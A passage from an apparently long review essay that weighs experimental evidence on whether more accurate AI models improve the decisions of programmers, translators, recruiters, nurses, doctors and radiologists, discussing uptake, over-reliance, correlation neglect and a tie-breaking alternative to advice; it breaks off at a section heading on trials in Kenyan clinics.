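The doctors started out wrong in 20 decisions where the model was right, and switched to the right answer in 10 of them, so uptake is 50%. They abandoned 6 of their 30 right answers when the model was wrong, so over-reliance is 20%. Their accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%, but the model was wrong in half of these cases, far more often than it would be at work. If the model is normally right 80% of the time, weighting the two columns to match gives an assisted accuracy of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 48%, or 73.6%.

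These estimates are rough. Six switches out of 30 are compatible with an over-reliance rate from about 8% to 39%, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the decisions come from the same few doctors and cases. Still, unlike an average rating of 4.9, an afternoon's test with five doctors would have shown that they sometimes follow bad advice, and in which cases.

Writing down an answer before seeing a model's advice may itself improve the final decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made their best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the computer's. A study that records doctors' answers before and after they see the advice may therefore overstate how useful the advice will be if, in practice, the software will show its suggestion as soon as the doctor opens the record. To avoid this, researchers can give the advice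 to some doctors and not others, and compare their decisions.

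## Experiments that give people better and worse models

Comparing people who have a model's advice with people who don't shows whether that model helps. To learn whether a higher-scoring model helps more, researchers have to give different models to similar people doing the same tasks. Few have done so, because every extra model needs another group of participants. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve earlier studies of programmers working with AI, each of which used only one model.

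### Programmers with seven models

Mozannar and colleagues gave 243 people short programming tasks and measured how fast they worked. About 80% of the participants were computer science students and 11% worked in software development. Each person had one of seven models, or no model if they were in the control group. The models differed clearly in their scores on HumanEval, a benchmark that runs tests on a model's solutions to short coding problems. From weakest to strongest, they were CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5, each in a chat version and an autocomplete version, plus GPT-4o in chat only. All of them are far behind today's models, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but its design is still unusual.

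Participants had 35 minutes to finish as many of 17 tasks as they could. No model could solve all 17 by itself. The models couldn't see the task description, so a programmer had to explain what she wanted, as she would at work. Participants without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model (chat and autocomplete together) | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
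|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 5.1 |

Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and no model clearly raised the number of tasks that people finished.

The chat versions allow a closer comparison between benchmark scores and speed. CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. People with GPT-4o weren't detectably faster than people with GPT-3.5. (Mozannar and colleagues added the GPT-4o group later, when that model came out, so they didn't assign people to it at random along with the others.)

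They suggest that, after a certain point, higher benchmark scores may not translate into practical help. The data fit this idea but hardly establish it, because only about 25 to 35 people used each model. The interval for the first gain runs from 2.8% to 38.7%. True gains of 3% and 13% would both lie inside their intervals and would be almost exactly proportional to the gains in benchmark score.

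People with a model spent 26.3% less time on data-manipulation tasks and 17.1% less time editing existing code than people without one, but 11.4% more time on algorithmic problems. The algorithmic problems came from HumanEval, the benchmark used to rank the models. This breakdown is only suggestive, but people got the least help on the kind of problem that the benchmark tests.

Programmers' reactions were no better than the benchmark as a guide to which models saved time. CodeLlama-34b saved more than a minute per task, yet people rated it lower than CodeLlama-7b and accepted fewer of its suggestions. The difference in acceptance could be chance. In chat, CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to answer and the other two models about 5, and several people complained about the wait. Many autocomplete users said the suggestions ignored the context of their code. Mozannar and colleagues also tracked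 whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the results for speed. A company could collect this measure from ordinary use.

### Professionals with thirteen models

An experiment with more models can show a trend more clearly. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, each using one of 13 language models or none. For every tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

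In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by 8%. At that rate, a task that takes three hours now would take about two with the models available in five years. The gains were much smaller for tasks in which the model had to use tools than for plain analysis.

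These two experiments are the best evidence for the weak form of the claim, since the participants were professionals and the models covered a wide range. But Merali compared models by compute and age, not by held-out accuracy. Newer generations of models tend to use more compute and score higher on held-out data, so a buyer can expect more help from a model that is years newer than another. The results are much weaker evidence about two rival models whose scores differ by a few points. Translating and analysing also differ from taking advice on a decision, because a translator can save time by starting from a better draft, while a doctor benefits only if the advice changes a diagnosis that would have been wrong.

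### The same accuracy with different errors

Researchers can hold a model's accuracy fixed and change the kind of errors it makes, to see how much the kind of error matters. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* with 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

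Each player judged 40 clips alone, practised on 40 more with a simulated assistant and feedback, and then judged a final 40 with the assistant but no feedback. Half the clips showed stalls. The assistant had three versions, each correct 75% of the time. The last two columns give the accuracy of the 33 players with middling skill, whose unaided accuracy averaged 68%.

| Assistant | Right on stalled clips | Right on flowing clips | Players alone | Players with assistant |
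|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 70% |
| Seldom reports a stall | 55% | 95% | 68% | 72% |
| Often reports a stall | 95% | 55% | 70% | 80% |

Only the improvement from 70% to 80% was statistically significant. Players were already good at recognising flowing vessels but missed many stalls. The third assistant found nearly all the stalls, and its mistakes were to report stalls in vessels that players could see were flowing. Across all skill levels, players accepted 32% of its wrong answers, compared with 52% for the assistant that seldom reported a stall. Few players knew why an assistant suited them, since most thought theirs made equal numbers of both kinds of error.

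The evidence for this effect is weak. Only eight of the middling players worked with the third assistant, and the three versions didn't differ significantly when Inkpen and colleagues included players of every skill level.

The three assistants' equal accuracy also depended on the equal mix of flowing and stalled clips. In the real game, flowing clips are four times as common as stalled ones. On that mix, the assistant that often reports stalls would be only 63% accurate, and the one that seldom does would be 87% accurate. If players kept the same success rates on each kind of clip, both groups would be right about 79% of the time with help, up from 73% and 71% without it. So 24 more points of held-out accuracy would add only about two points to the players' improvement. People might react differently to the new mix, but the calculation shows that a difference in accuracy can matter little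 when most of it comes from cases people already find easy.

Guo and colleagues also held accuracy fixed, while varying how much information a model could add to people's own guesses. They had 421 online participants guess the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but two of them, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, appeared only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled numbers. One model used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The models' average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, but by Guo and colleagues' measure the first could add about twice as much information to people's own guesses.

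The first model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0, with overlapping intervals. The gap was much larger (6.9 versus 5.3 points) among participants who saw an explanation highlighting the facts from which the model drew its complementary information.

If the groups were about the same size, these figures imply that participants who didn't see the highlighting improved by about 5.9 points with the more informative model and 6.3 with the less informative one. The extra information therefore seems to have helped only when people could see where it was. This is awkward for the theory, because Guo and colleagues built the task as a proof of concept and deliberately hid information from people, so complementary information should have helped easily. A model can have the information an expert is missing and still not help her much if it gives her only a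 number.

### The same answers shown differently

Developers can also change how useful advice is without changing any of the model's answers. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made advice look more confident than it should have been. Crowdworkers answered yes-or-no questions by moving a pointer along a scale, then saw the advice as a mark on the same scale and could move their pointer again. The four tasks were to identify a painting's period, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment and a person's income level. The original advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which gave roughly calibrated confidence.

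In the first round, people changed their answer or their confidence only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict when people would do so and by how much, then used it to find the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers. The resulting adjustment raised the displayed confidence and set a high minimum for it, but never changed which answer the advice favoured. New participants then saw either the original or the inflated confidence. Those who saw the inflated confidence gave more accurate final answers, and the difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined American and British participants. In the British groups, inflating the confidence raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities.

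The accounting formula for assisted accuracy shows why a distortion can help. Suppose people become more willing to switch whether the advice is right or wrong, and uptake and over-reliance both rise by the same amount d. Assisted accuracy then changes by d × (m − e), where m is the accuracy of the advice and e is the person's own accuracy. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people were right 64% of the time, so a ten-point rise in both uptake and over-reliance would add 2.6 points. On sarcasm, the figures were 78% and 73%, so the same rise would add only half a point. In the experiment, gains were also larger where the advice was more accurate.

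For an expert who is more accurate than the model, m − e is negative and the same trick makes her less accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test any expert tasks, and they say their method isn't suitable for practical use, partly because it can mislead people. Their participants also got no feedback on individual questions. A doctor who noticed that answers presented as nearly certain were often wrong would probably start to discount them.

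Developers can also show users a list of possible answers, and conformal prediction adjusts the length of that list to each case. Developers first record the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each of many held-out cases. They then find a cut-off that, say, 95% of those probabilities exceed, and in each new case they show the user every answer with a probability above it. If the new cases are of the same kind, the list will contain the right answer about 95% of the time, and it will be longer when the model's confidence is lower.

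In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal lists of possible answers than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. Zhang and colleagues found more mixed results in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). On easy pictures, conformal lists were no better than the model's single top answer or a fixed top-k list, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on pictures unlike the model's training data, especially when the list was short. So two kinds of list that contain the right answer equally often can differ in how much they help people, and which kind helps more depends partly on how hard the case is.

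### When better advice means less effort

People may also check advice less carefully as it improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a mathematical model of a recruiter who gets advice about each candidate. She can rely on the advice or check the application herself, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. She checks only when the advice leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. She is always right when the advice is useless, because she always checks, and when it is perfect, because she doesn't need to. When the advice is somewhere in between, she sometimes skips the check and makes a mistake, so her accuracy first falls and then rises as the advice improves.

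This result depends heavily on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort is never wrong. Advice could not make such a recruiter more accurate, but real recruiters are far from perfect.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications and judged which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters had advice that was always right, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time, or they had no advice. The first 12 applications were for practice and the other 32 counted.

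The recruiters did best with perfect advice. In a critical blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the paper's regression results that recruiters were 72.3% accurate without advice, 75.4% with the weaker model and 74.4% with the stronger one. The one-point difference between the models wasn't significant, but there was a significant difference on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. Recruiters with the weaker model also spent longer on each application, which fits Dell'Acqua's explanation.

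This is weak evidence that a better model makes people less accurate, but the lack of improvement is still striking. If errors are independent and uptake and over-reliance match the averages used earlier (34% and 20%), people should have been about 76% accurate with the weaker model and 78% accurate with the stronger one. Their accuracy was about as predicted with the weaker model, but almost four points lower than predicted with the stronger one.

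Collins points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the stronger model as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some" mistakes. This wording may have caused the difference in effort, in which case a company could avoid the problem by describing its better model more cautiously. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy, but he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. He also argues that a company would do better to let the 85% model decide alone. That is a good argument for automating this task, although the advice did help the recruiters on average.

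### Cases where the model misleads

An average over many cases can hide serious harm in a few of them. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who study how people work with machines, therefore test people separately on cases where a model does well and cases where it does badly. They describe one such experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked without AI help, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, with notes that marked relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

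Morey, Rayo and Woods scored participants by how well their concern separated emergencies from other patients. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of 100% means that participants were no more worried about the emergencies than about the other patients, and a larger loss means that they were more worried about the other patients.

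The model did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own. The nurses knew enough to overrule it, but its misleading predictions led them to misjudge those cases. The notes on the data made no significant difference when people also saw a prediction, even where the data contradicted it. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo thought it overwhelmed everything else on the screen. A less prominent display might have done less harm.

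These figures come from the model's best and worst cases, so they don't show that it would do harm overall. If every case brought either a 60% gain or a 108% loss, people would still benefit on average as long as fewer than about 36% of cases brought a loss. Most models meant for hospitals would probably meet that standard. But in an average, small improvements for many routine patients can offset a missed emergency, which few hospitals would accept.

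### From students and crowdworkers to experts

The experiments suggest that people do better with a more accurate model when the difference in accuracy is large. When the difference is smaller, the gain may be too small to detect, as with the later models in the programming experiment. The gain may disappear if people make less effort, or if the better model's extra correct answers come in cases that people already get right. People are most likely to do worse with a better model when they believe a model's errors in cases they would have judged correctly alone, as the nurses did.

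The gains would probably be smaller for experts. Merali's less skilled translators gained most, and so did the weakest players in Inkpen and colleagues' experiment, who went from 51% to 67%. The nine best players stayed at 88%, but nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

It is less clear whether experts are better protected against bad advice. The best Stall Catchers players accepted only 20% of the assistant's wrong answers, while the weakest accepted 64%. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker model but worse with the stronger one, apparently because they were more willing to go against the advice, whether or not it was right. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from a model's mistakes.

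Experts also need to be more discerning than novices to benefit from the same model. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the user's. In every 100 cases, a novice who is right half the time makes 40 mistakes that the model could correct and gives 10 right answers that it could spoil. She benefits only if her over-reliance is less than four times her uptake. An expert who is right 90% of the time makes only 8 mistakes that the model could correct and gives 18 right answers that it could spoil. She benefits only if her uptake is more than 2.25 times her over-reliance.

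## Experiments that compare experts with and without an accurate model

An expert who is less accurate than a model could match it by copying its answers. To measure how much of the gap the model's advice closes in practice, researchers have to record the accuracy of unaided experts, assisted experts and the model alone on the same cases. In the nephrology trial described in the first section, GPT-5 scored 40 points higher than the unaided doctors and its advice raised their accuracy by 20 points, closing about half of the gap. In other experiments, advice closed anywhere from none of the gap to nearly all of it.

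### The average over 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Because the tasks used different scores, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores.

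People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unaided people. But people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). The result of this second comparison depended heavily on the kind of experiment.

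| Kind of experiment | People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone |
|---|---|
| People alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI did better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People chose from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significant) |

Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That may be true, but the first two rows could differ even if everyone were equally good at this. If errors are independent, uptake is 50% and over-reliance is 10%, then by the accounting formula a person who is right 80% of the time reaches 84.6% with a 70% accurate model, which is better than either alone. The 60% accurate person in the first section's example reached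 only 74.8% with an 80% accurate model, which is worse than the model alone.

The meta-analysis also gives some support for choosing accurate models. People working with an AI gained 0.74 over working alone when the AI was stronger than they were, and 0.46 when it was weaker. This comparison, like the similar one in *AutoAnalysis*, is between experiments with different tasks.

The overall gain of 0.64 is probably an overestimate. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if people did better with AI than without it, and they didn't correct for this. They found no such signs for the shortfall of 0.23. Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so neither average reliably predicts the result for a particular hospital and model. The later *AutoAnalysis*, which covered generative AI, found a slightly smaller gain over people alone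 (0.53) and a larger shortfall (0.35).

Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence, two common ideas for improving advice, made no significant difference on average. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about whether dividing the work would be better than giving advice.

### The nephrology trial in detail

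Bentegeac and colleagues assigned 53 participants to work with GPT-5 and 44 to work without any model or other reference source. Together they completed 556 case evaluations. Participants in the AI group first gave their own answer, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Top-1 accuracy was 51.5% with advice and 33.0% without it, and the gap in top-3 accuracy was slightly larger. The two groups took about the same time.

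Before they saw the advice, however, participants in the AI group had a top-3 accuracy of 25.4%, almost 12 points below the group without AI. Without a control group, the gain from the advice would have appeared to be 32 points, but the difference between the randomised groups was 20. The AI group may have been weaker by chance, since its members had a median of 10 years' experience and the others had 15. The AI group may also have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could revise.

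If the doctors did make less effort, the uptake of 48% (85 of 178 answers) also overstates how much the advice helped. Some of those 85 corrections may have fixed mistakes that they would not have made if they had expected no help.

Over-reliance is harder to work out. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only 1 of 69 initially right answers (1.5%) became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seems to include answers where GPT-5 agreed, because the published percentages fit a total of 268 answers in the AI group, of which 25.4%, or 68, were initially right. Over-reliance counts only cases in which the model was wrong, so the true denominator must be smaller. If GPT-5 was wrong in ten of those cases, for example, over-reliance was 10%. Either way, the advice did little damage in this trial, because it spoiled only one of about 268 answers.

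GPT-5's lead may have been larger than it looks, judging by the same counts. About 200 of the doctors' first answers were wrong, and GPT-5 was right in 178 of those cases, or 89%, but its reported accuracy was 77.1%. Both figures can describe the same set of answers only if GPT-5 was wrong in more than half of the cases that doctors got right at first, which would be strange. More likely, the 77.1% was calculated with different weights for the cases, since many participants didn't finish all ten. The claim that doctors captured half of the lead is therefore approximate.

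### Why trials with doctors disagree

Other trials have found gains ranging from almost nothing to nearly 30 points. Bentegeac and colleagues compare their result with three of these trials. Goh and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of building AI into a doctor's diagnostic work. Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave doctors in a lower-middle-income country a course in using AI before testing them. A fourth trial, by Goh and colleagues (2025), used GPT-4 for patient-care tasks, which include deciding what to do next.

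Two further studies more closely resemble clinical conversation and specialist practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025) had eye doctors answer on their own before showing them the output of AMIE, a medical model from Google.

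| Study | Setting | Without advice | With advice | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Diagnosis, compared with conventional references | Baseline | 2 points higher (not significant) | About 16 points higher |
| Everett, 2026 | Diagnosis, compared with conventional references | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Qazi, 2026 | Diagnosis after a course in using AI | 42.6% | 71.4% | – |
| Goh, 2025 | Patient-care tasks | Baseline | Modestly higher | – |
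| Bentegeac, 2026 | Difficult kidney cases, no references | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich, 2026 | Difficult simulated consultations, no references | 62.3% | 74.6% | No clear difference from either |
| Sevgi, 2025: residents | Written eye cases, before and after advice | 96% | 97% | 92% |
| Sevgi, 2025: fellows | Same | 88% | 94% | 92% |
| Sevgi, 2025: consultants | Same | 90% | 95% | 92% |

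The last five rows give top-3 accuracy. The other trials used their own scores, so the levels are not comparable between them.

The results vary partly because the doctors without AI had different resources. They could use conventional references in the first two trials but had nothing to consult in the nephrology and consultation trials. Doctors at work can look things up or ask a colleague, so the gains of 20 and 12 points are probably larger than the same tools would produce in practice.

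How much advice can help also depends on how difficult the cases are. The eye doctors already had the right diagnosis among their first three in 91% of cases, so advice could have raised that figure by at most nine percentage points. On the kidney cases, there was room to improve by 63 points.

How doctors work with the model probably matters as well. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, using the model closed about an eighth of the gap between doctors and the model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, which also compared AI with conventional references, doctors closed about half of the gap with one workflow and two thirds with the other. Bentegeac and colleagues think their own fixed suggestions may have encouraged doctors to consider the advice carefully, and that a chat window might work less well.

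The case for training is weaker. Qazi and colleagues found the largest gain, but their doctors also started from a low level. Bad advice can still mislead trained doctors. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a separate trial by Qazi's group, in doctors trained to use AI, as part of the evidence that wrong output makes clinicians less accurate.

All these explanations come from comparing trials that differ in many ways, including the model. To measure how much the interface or training contributes, researchers would have to randomise that factor while keeping the model and the cases the same.

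### Right and wrong suggestions in a consultation

The consultation trial also shows how easily researchers can mismeasure over-reliance. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model and based on 40 difficult cases. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, had access only to the conversation. It showed the doctors its suggestions in 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, it generated suggestions but did not show them.

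When the displayed suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who never saw the wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Doctors and models make many of the same mistakes, so only the difference between the groups can count as an effect of the advice. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37.

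By the published counts, doctors' first diagnosis matched a right suggestion in 82% of consultations when they saw it and 64% when they didn't. Seeing a right suggestion therefore raised the match rate by about 18 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one raised it by about 16. The counts are small, but they give no sign that the doctors could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Advice can still help doctors who can't tell the difference if it is right often enough, and here it was right in 62% of consultations.

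Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the advice raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the study judged each case's difficulty by how often unaided doctors got it wrong, using about three consultations per case. A case that three doctors happened to get wrong would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would seem to do well on it by comparison. Consultations with the assistant took 11% longer. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

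### Eye doctors who did better than the model

The ophthalmology study is one of the few in which experts with advice did better than both the experts alone and the model alone. Nine eye doctors reviewed 100 written cases, with three doctors on each. They put the right diagnosis first in 83.7% of answers before seeing the advice and about 87% after, compared with 83% for the model, AMIE. They changed their list of diagnoses in about a third of cases.

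Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, which had no control group. The nephrology trial shows why a control group matters, since the eye doctors may also have improved simply by looking at a case a second time.

Each grade had only three doctors, so the differences between grades are weak evidence about the effect of seniority. The residents were the most accurate before the advice and hardly improved with it. Sevgi and colleagues suggest that residents still practise general ophthalmology and study for exams, whereas senior doctors work in narrower fields and can benefit from a reminder on cases outside them. Advice may therefore help a specialist more than a trainee when the case is outside the specialist's field.

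Consultants improved after seeing AMIE's advice and residents did not, even though residents preferred AMIE's answers more often. In a blind comparison with a colleague's answer, residents preferred AMIE's 67% of the time and consultants 36% of the time.

### Radiologists who gained nothing on average

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist saw the model's predictions for some X-rays but not others, and likewise for the patients' clinical histories. For each possible condition, the radiologist estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether to follow it up. The reference label was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

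The model had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Perfectly combining its predictions with a typical radiologist's judgement would have given an AUC of 0.88. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' judgements about 18% closer to them on average, but the radiologists were no more accurate and took 4% longer. The clinical history, which was not an input to the model, reduced their average error by 4%.

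The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists became more accurate when the model gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. Seeing the predictions also improved radiologists' accuracy when they were unsure, and reduced it when they were already confident, usually correctly, that the patient didn't have the condition.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combine the two sources of evidence. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale. The equation that fitted best was roughly

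final log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the model

A perfect user would give both terms a weight of 1. The weight of 0.26 means that radiologists moved only about a quarter as far as the model's evidence, taken at face value, would justify. This caution alone could not have made them worse, because they would still have moved in the right direction.

The harm came from correlation neglect, which means double counting the evidence that the expert and the model share. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient has the condition. The model's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 30%. She should probably lower her estimate, since the shadow raised the model's estimate less than hers. But if she ignores the overlap, she will take the 30% as a further sign of disease because it is three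 times the usual rate. With the estimated weights, her probability would rise from 50% to 59%.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports how often this happened. In 22% of readings, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would have moved her estimate in the wrong direction, and the predictions increased the average error in these readings by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 54%, she would have moved it in the right direction but possibly too far, and the error rose by 0.033. In the other 25%, ignoring the overlap could not make her move it too far, and the error fell by 0.111. Weighted by frequency, these three effects add up to almost zero.

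This is the best evidence that professionals double-count evidence, as the theory assumes, and that double-counting can cancel all the benefit of a model more accurate than most of them. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the model's output and most had used AI before, so unfamiliarity is not an obvious explanation. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

However, the experiment used a model from 2019, and current models may be confident and right more often. The reference label is an opinion, though the results held when the label was constructed in several other ways. Also, 48% of the radiologists did improve with the predictions.

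### A second person instead of advice

If people are bad at judging advice, one alternative is not to show it to them. *Beyond AI advice* describes a scheme in which a person and a model judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also sees no advice, casts the deciding vote.

The researchers tested the tie-breaking scheme on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and spotting fake videos. They used the answers of people who had worked alone to calculate how accurate the scheme would have been, then compared that with the accuracy of people who had received advice. The scheme did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points and by 4.5 points on average, although the difference was clearly above zero in only six.

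When the first person was wrong and the model was right, the tie-breaker sided with the model 71% of the time, while people who received advice switched to the model's answer only 34% of the time. However, tie-breakers rejected only 47% of the model's errors, compared with 80% for advised people. Tie-breaking still did better overall because the models were right in 77% of cases. It could be the worse choice where a model's rare mistakes do serious harm.

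The table applies the formulas in *Beyond AI advice* to two invented examples with independent errors. In both examples, advised people have the average uptake and over-reliance from the ten datasets.

| | Person 60% accurate, model 80% | Person 80% accurate, model 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Person with advice | 68.5% | 82.2% |
| Tie-breaking scheme | 74.4% | 89.6% |
| Model alone | 80% | 80% |

The scheme does better than advice in both examples, but when the model is much more accurate than people, the model alone does better still. Real errors overlap, so real gains will be smaller. The scheme also needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. A hospital could keep costs down by using its senior doctors only to break ties.

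No one has yet run an experiment comparing the scheme with advice on these tasks, using real ties. A doctor who knows that a colleague and a model have disagreed may think harder about the case or try to guess which answer came from which, and either would change the result.

### Fix the interface, or let the model decide?

Bentegeac and colleagues attribute the 20-point gap between assisted doctors and GPT-5 to how doctors and models work together, and would look for improvements there. A more accurate model could not have helped in the cases where a doctor was initially wrong and didn't adopt GPT-5's correct answer. Differences between the Goh and Everett trials also suggest that the same kind of advice can be more useful in a better workflow.

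The results of attempted fixes are not encouraging, though. Explanations and confidence displays had no clear average effect in the meta-analysis. Explanations also did not raise dermatologists' accuracy in one of the ten datasets above, where the tie-breaking scheme added about three points. Better interfaces may exist, but the size of the gap doesn't show that anyone has found one.

The results could also mean that the model should decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign X-ray cases to the model, to a radiologist or to a radiologist with the model's predictions, counting both mistakes and the radiologist's time. The best policy rarely gave radiologists the predictions. Even in the cases where the predictions helped radiologists, the model did better alone. But the model did worse than radiologists when it was unsure. So if missing a condition is very harmful,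 the best policy sends about half of the cases to radiologists, most of whom would work without the predictions. Compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided, this policy would make fewer serious mistakes and save about $5 per patient in radiologists' time.

This is a good argument for dividing cases between people and models, at least for this model and for conditions that doctors consider one at a time, but it is not an argument for full automation. For language models, the argument for automation rests mostly on written cases, which favour the model because someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant findings and written them down in a form that leads to one diagnosis. In a clinic, gathering that information is a large part of the doctor's job.

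More realistic tasks provide similar evidence. In the consultation trial, where the assistant worked from a live conversation, the model alone was not clearly better than the unaided doctors. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a systematic review by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Much of that research used older models, so the share may well be higher now, but outperforming clinicians on written cases is still weak evidence that a model would outperform them in the clinic.

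Written cases also can't show how much advice helps in everyday practice, because researchers choose hard cases that leave room for improvement. Suppose advice raises scores by 20 points on hard cases but lowers them by one point on the rest, through distraction or an occasional bad suggestion. If one patient in 20 is a hard case, the gain and the loss almost cancel out. No trial in this section measured both effects on a normal mix of patients.

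Participants in these experiments also had to look at the advice, had no patients waiting, and did not treat anyone based on their diagnoses. A doctor at work may never open the tool, or make the right diagnosis but find that the drug is out of stock. Researchers have to follow real patients, as a trial in Kenya did, to find out whether better diagnoses improve their health.

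## Randomised trials in everyday professional work

In a live trial, researchers randomly assign real work to be done with or without a model's advice, then compare the results. They have run these trials in Kenyan clinics, open-source software projects, Swedish breast screening and two American child-protection agencies.

### Clinical officers in Kenya

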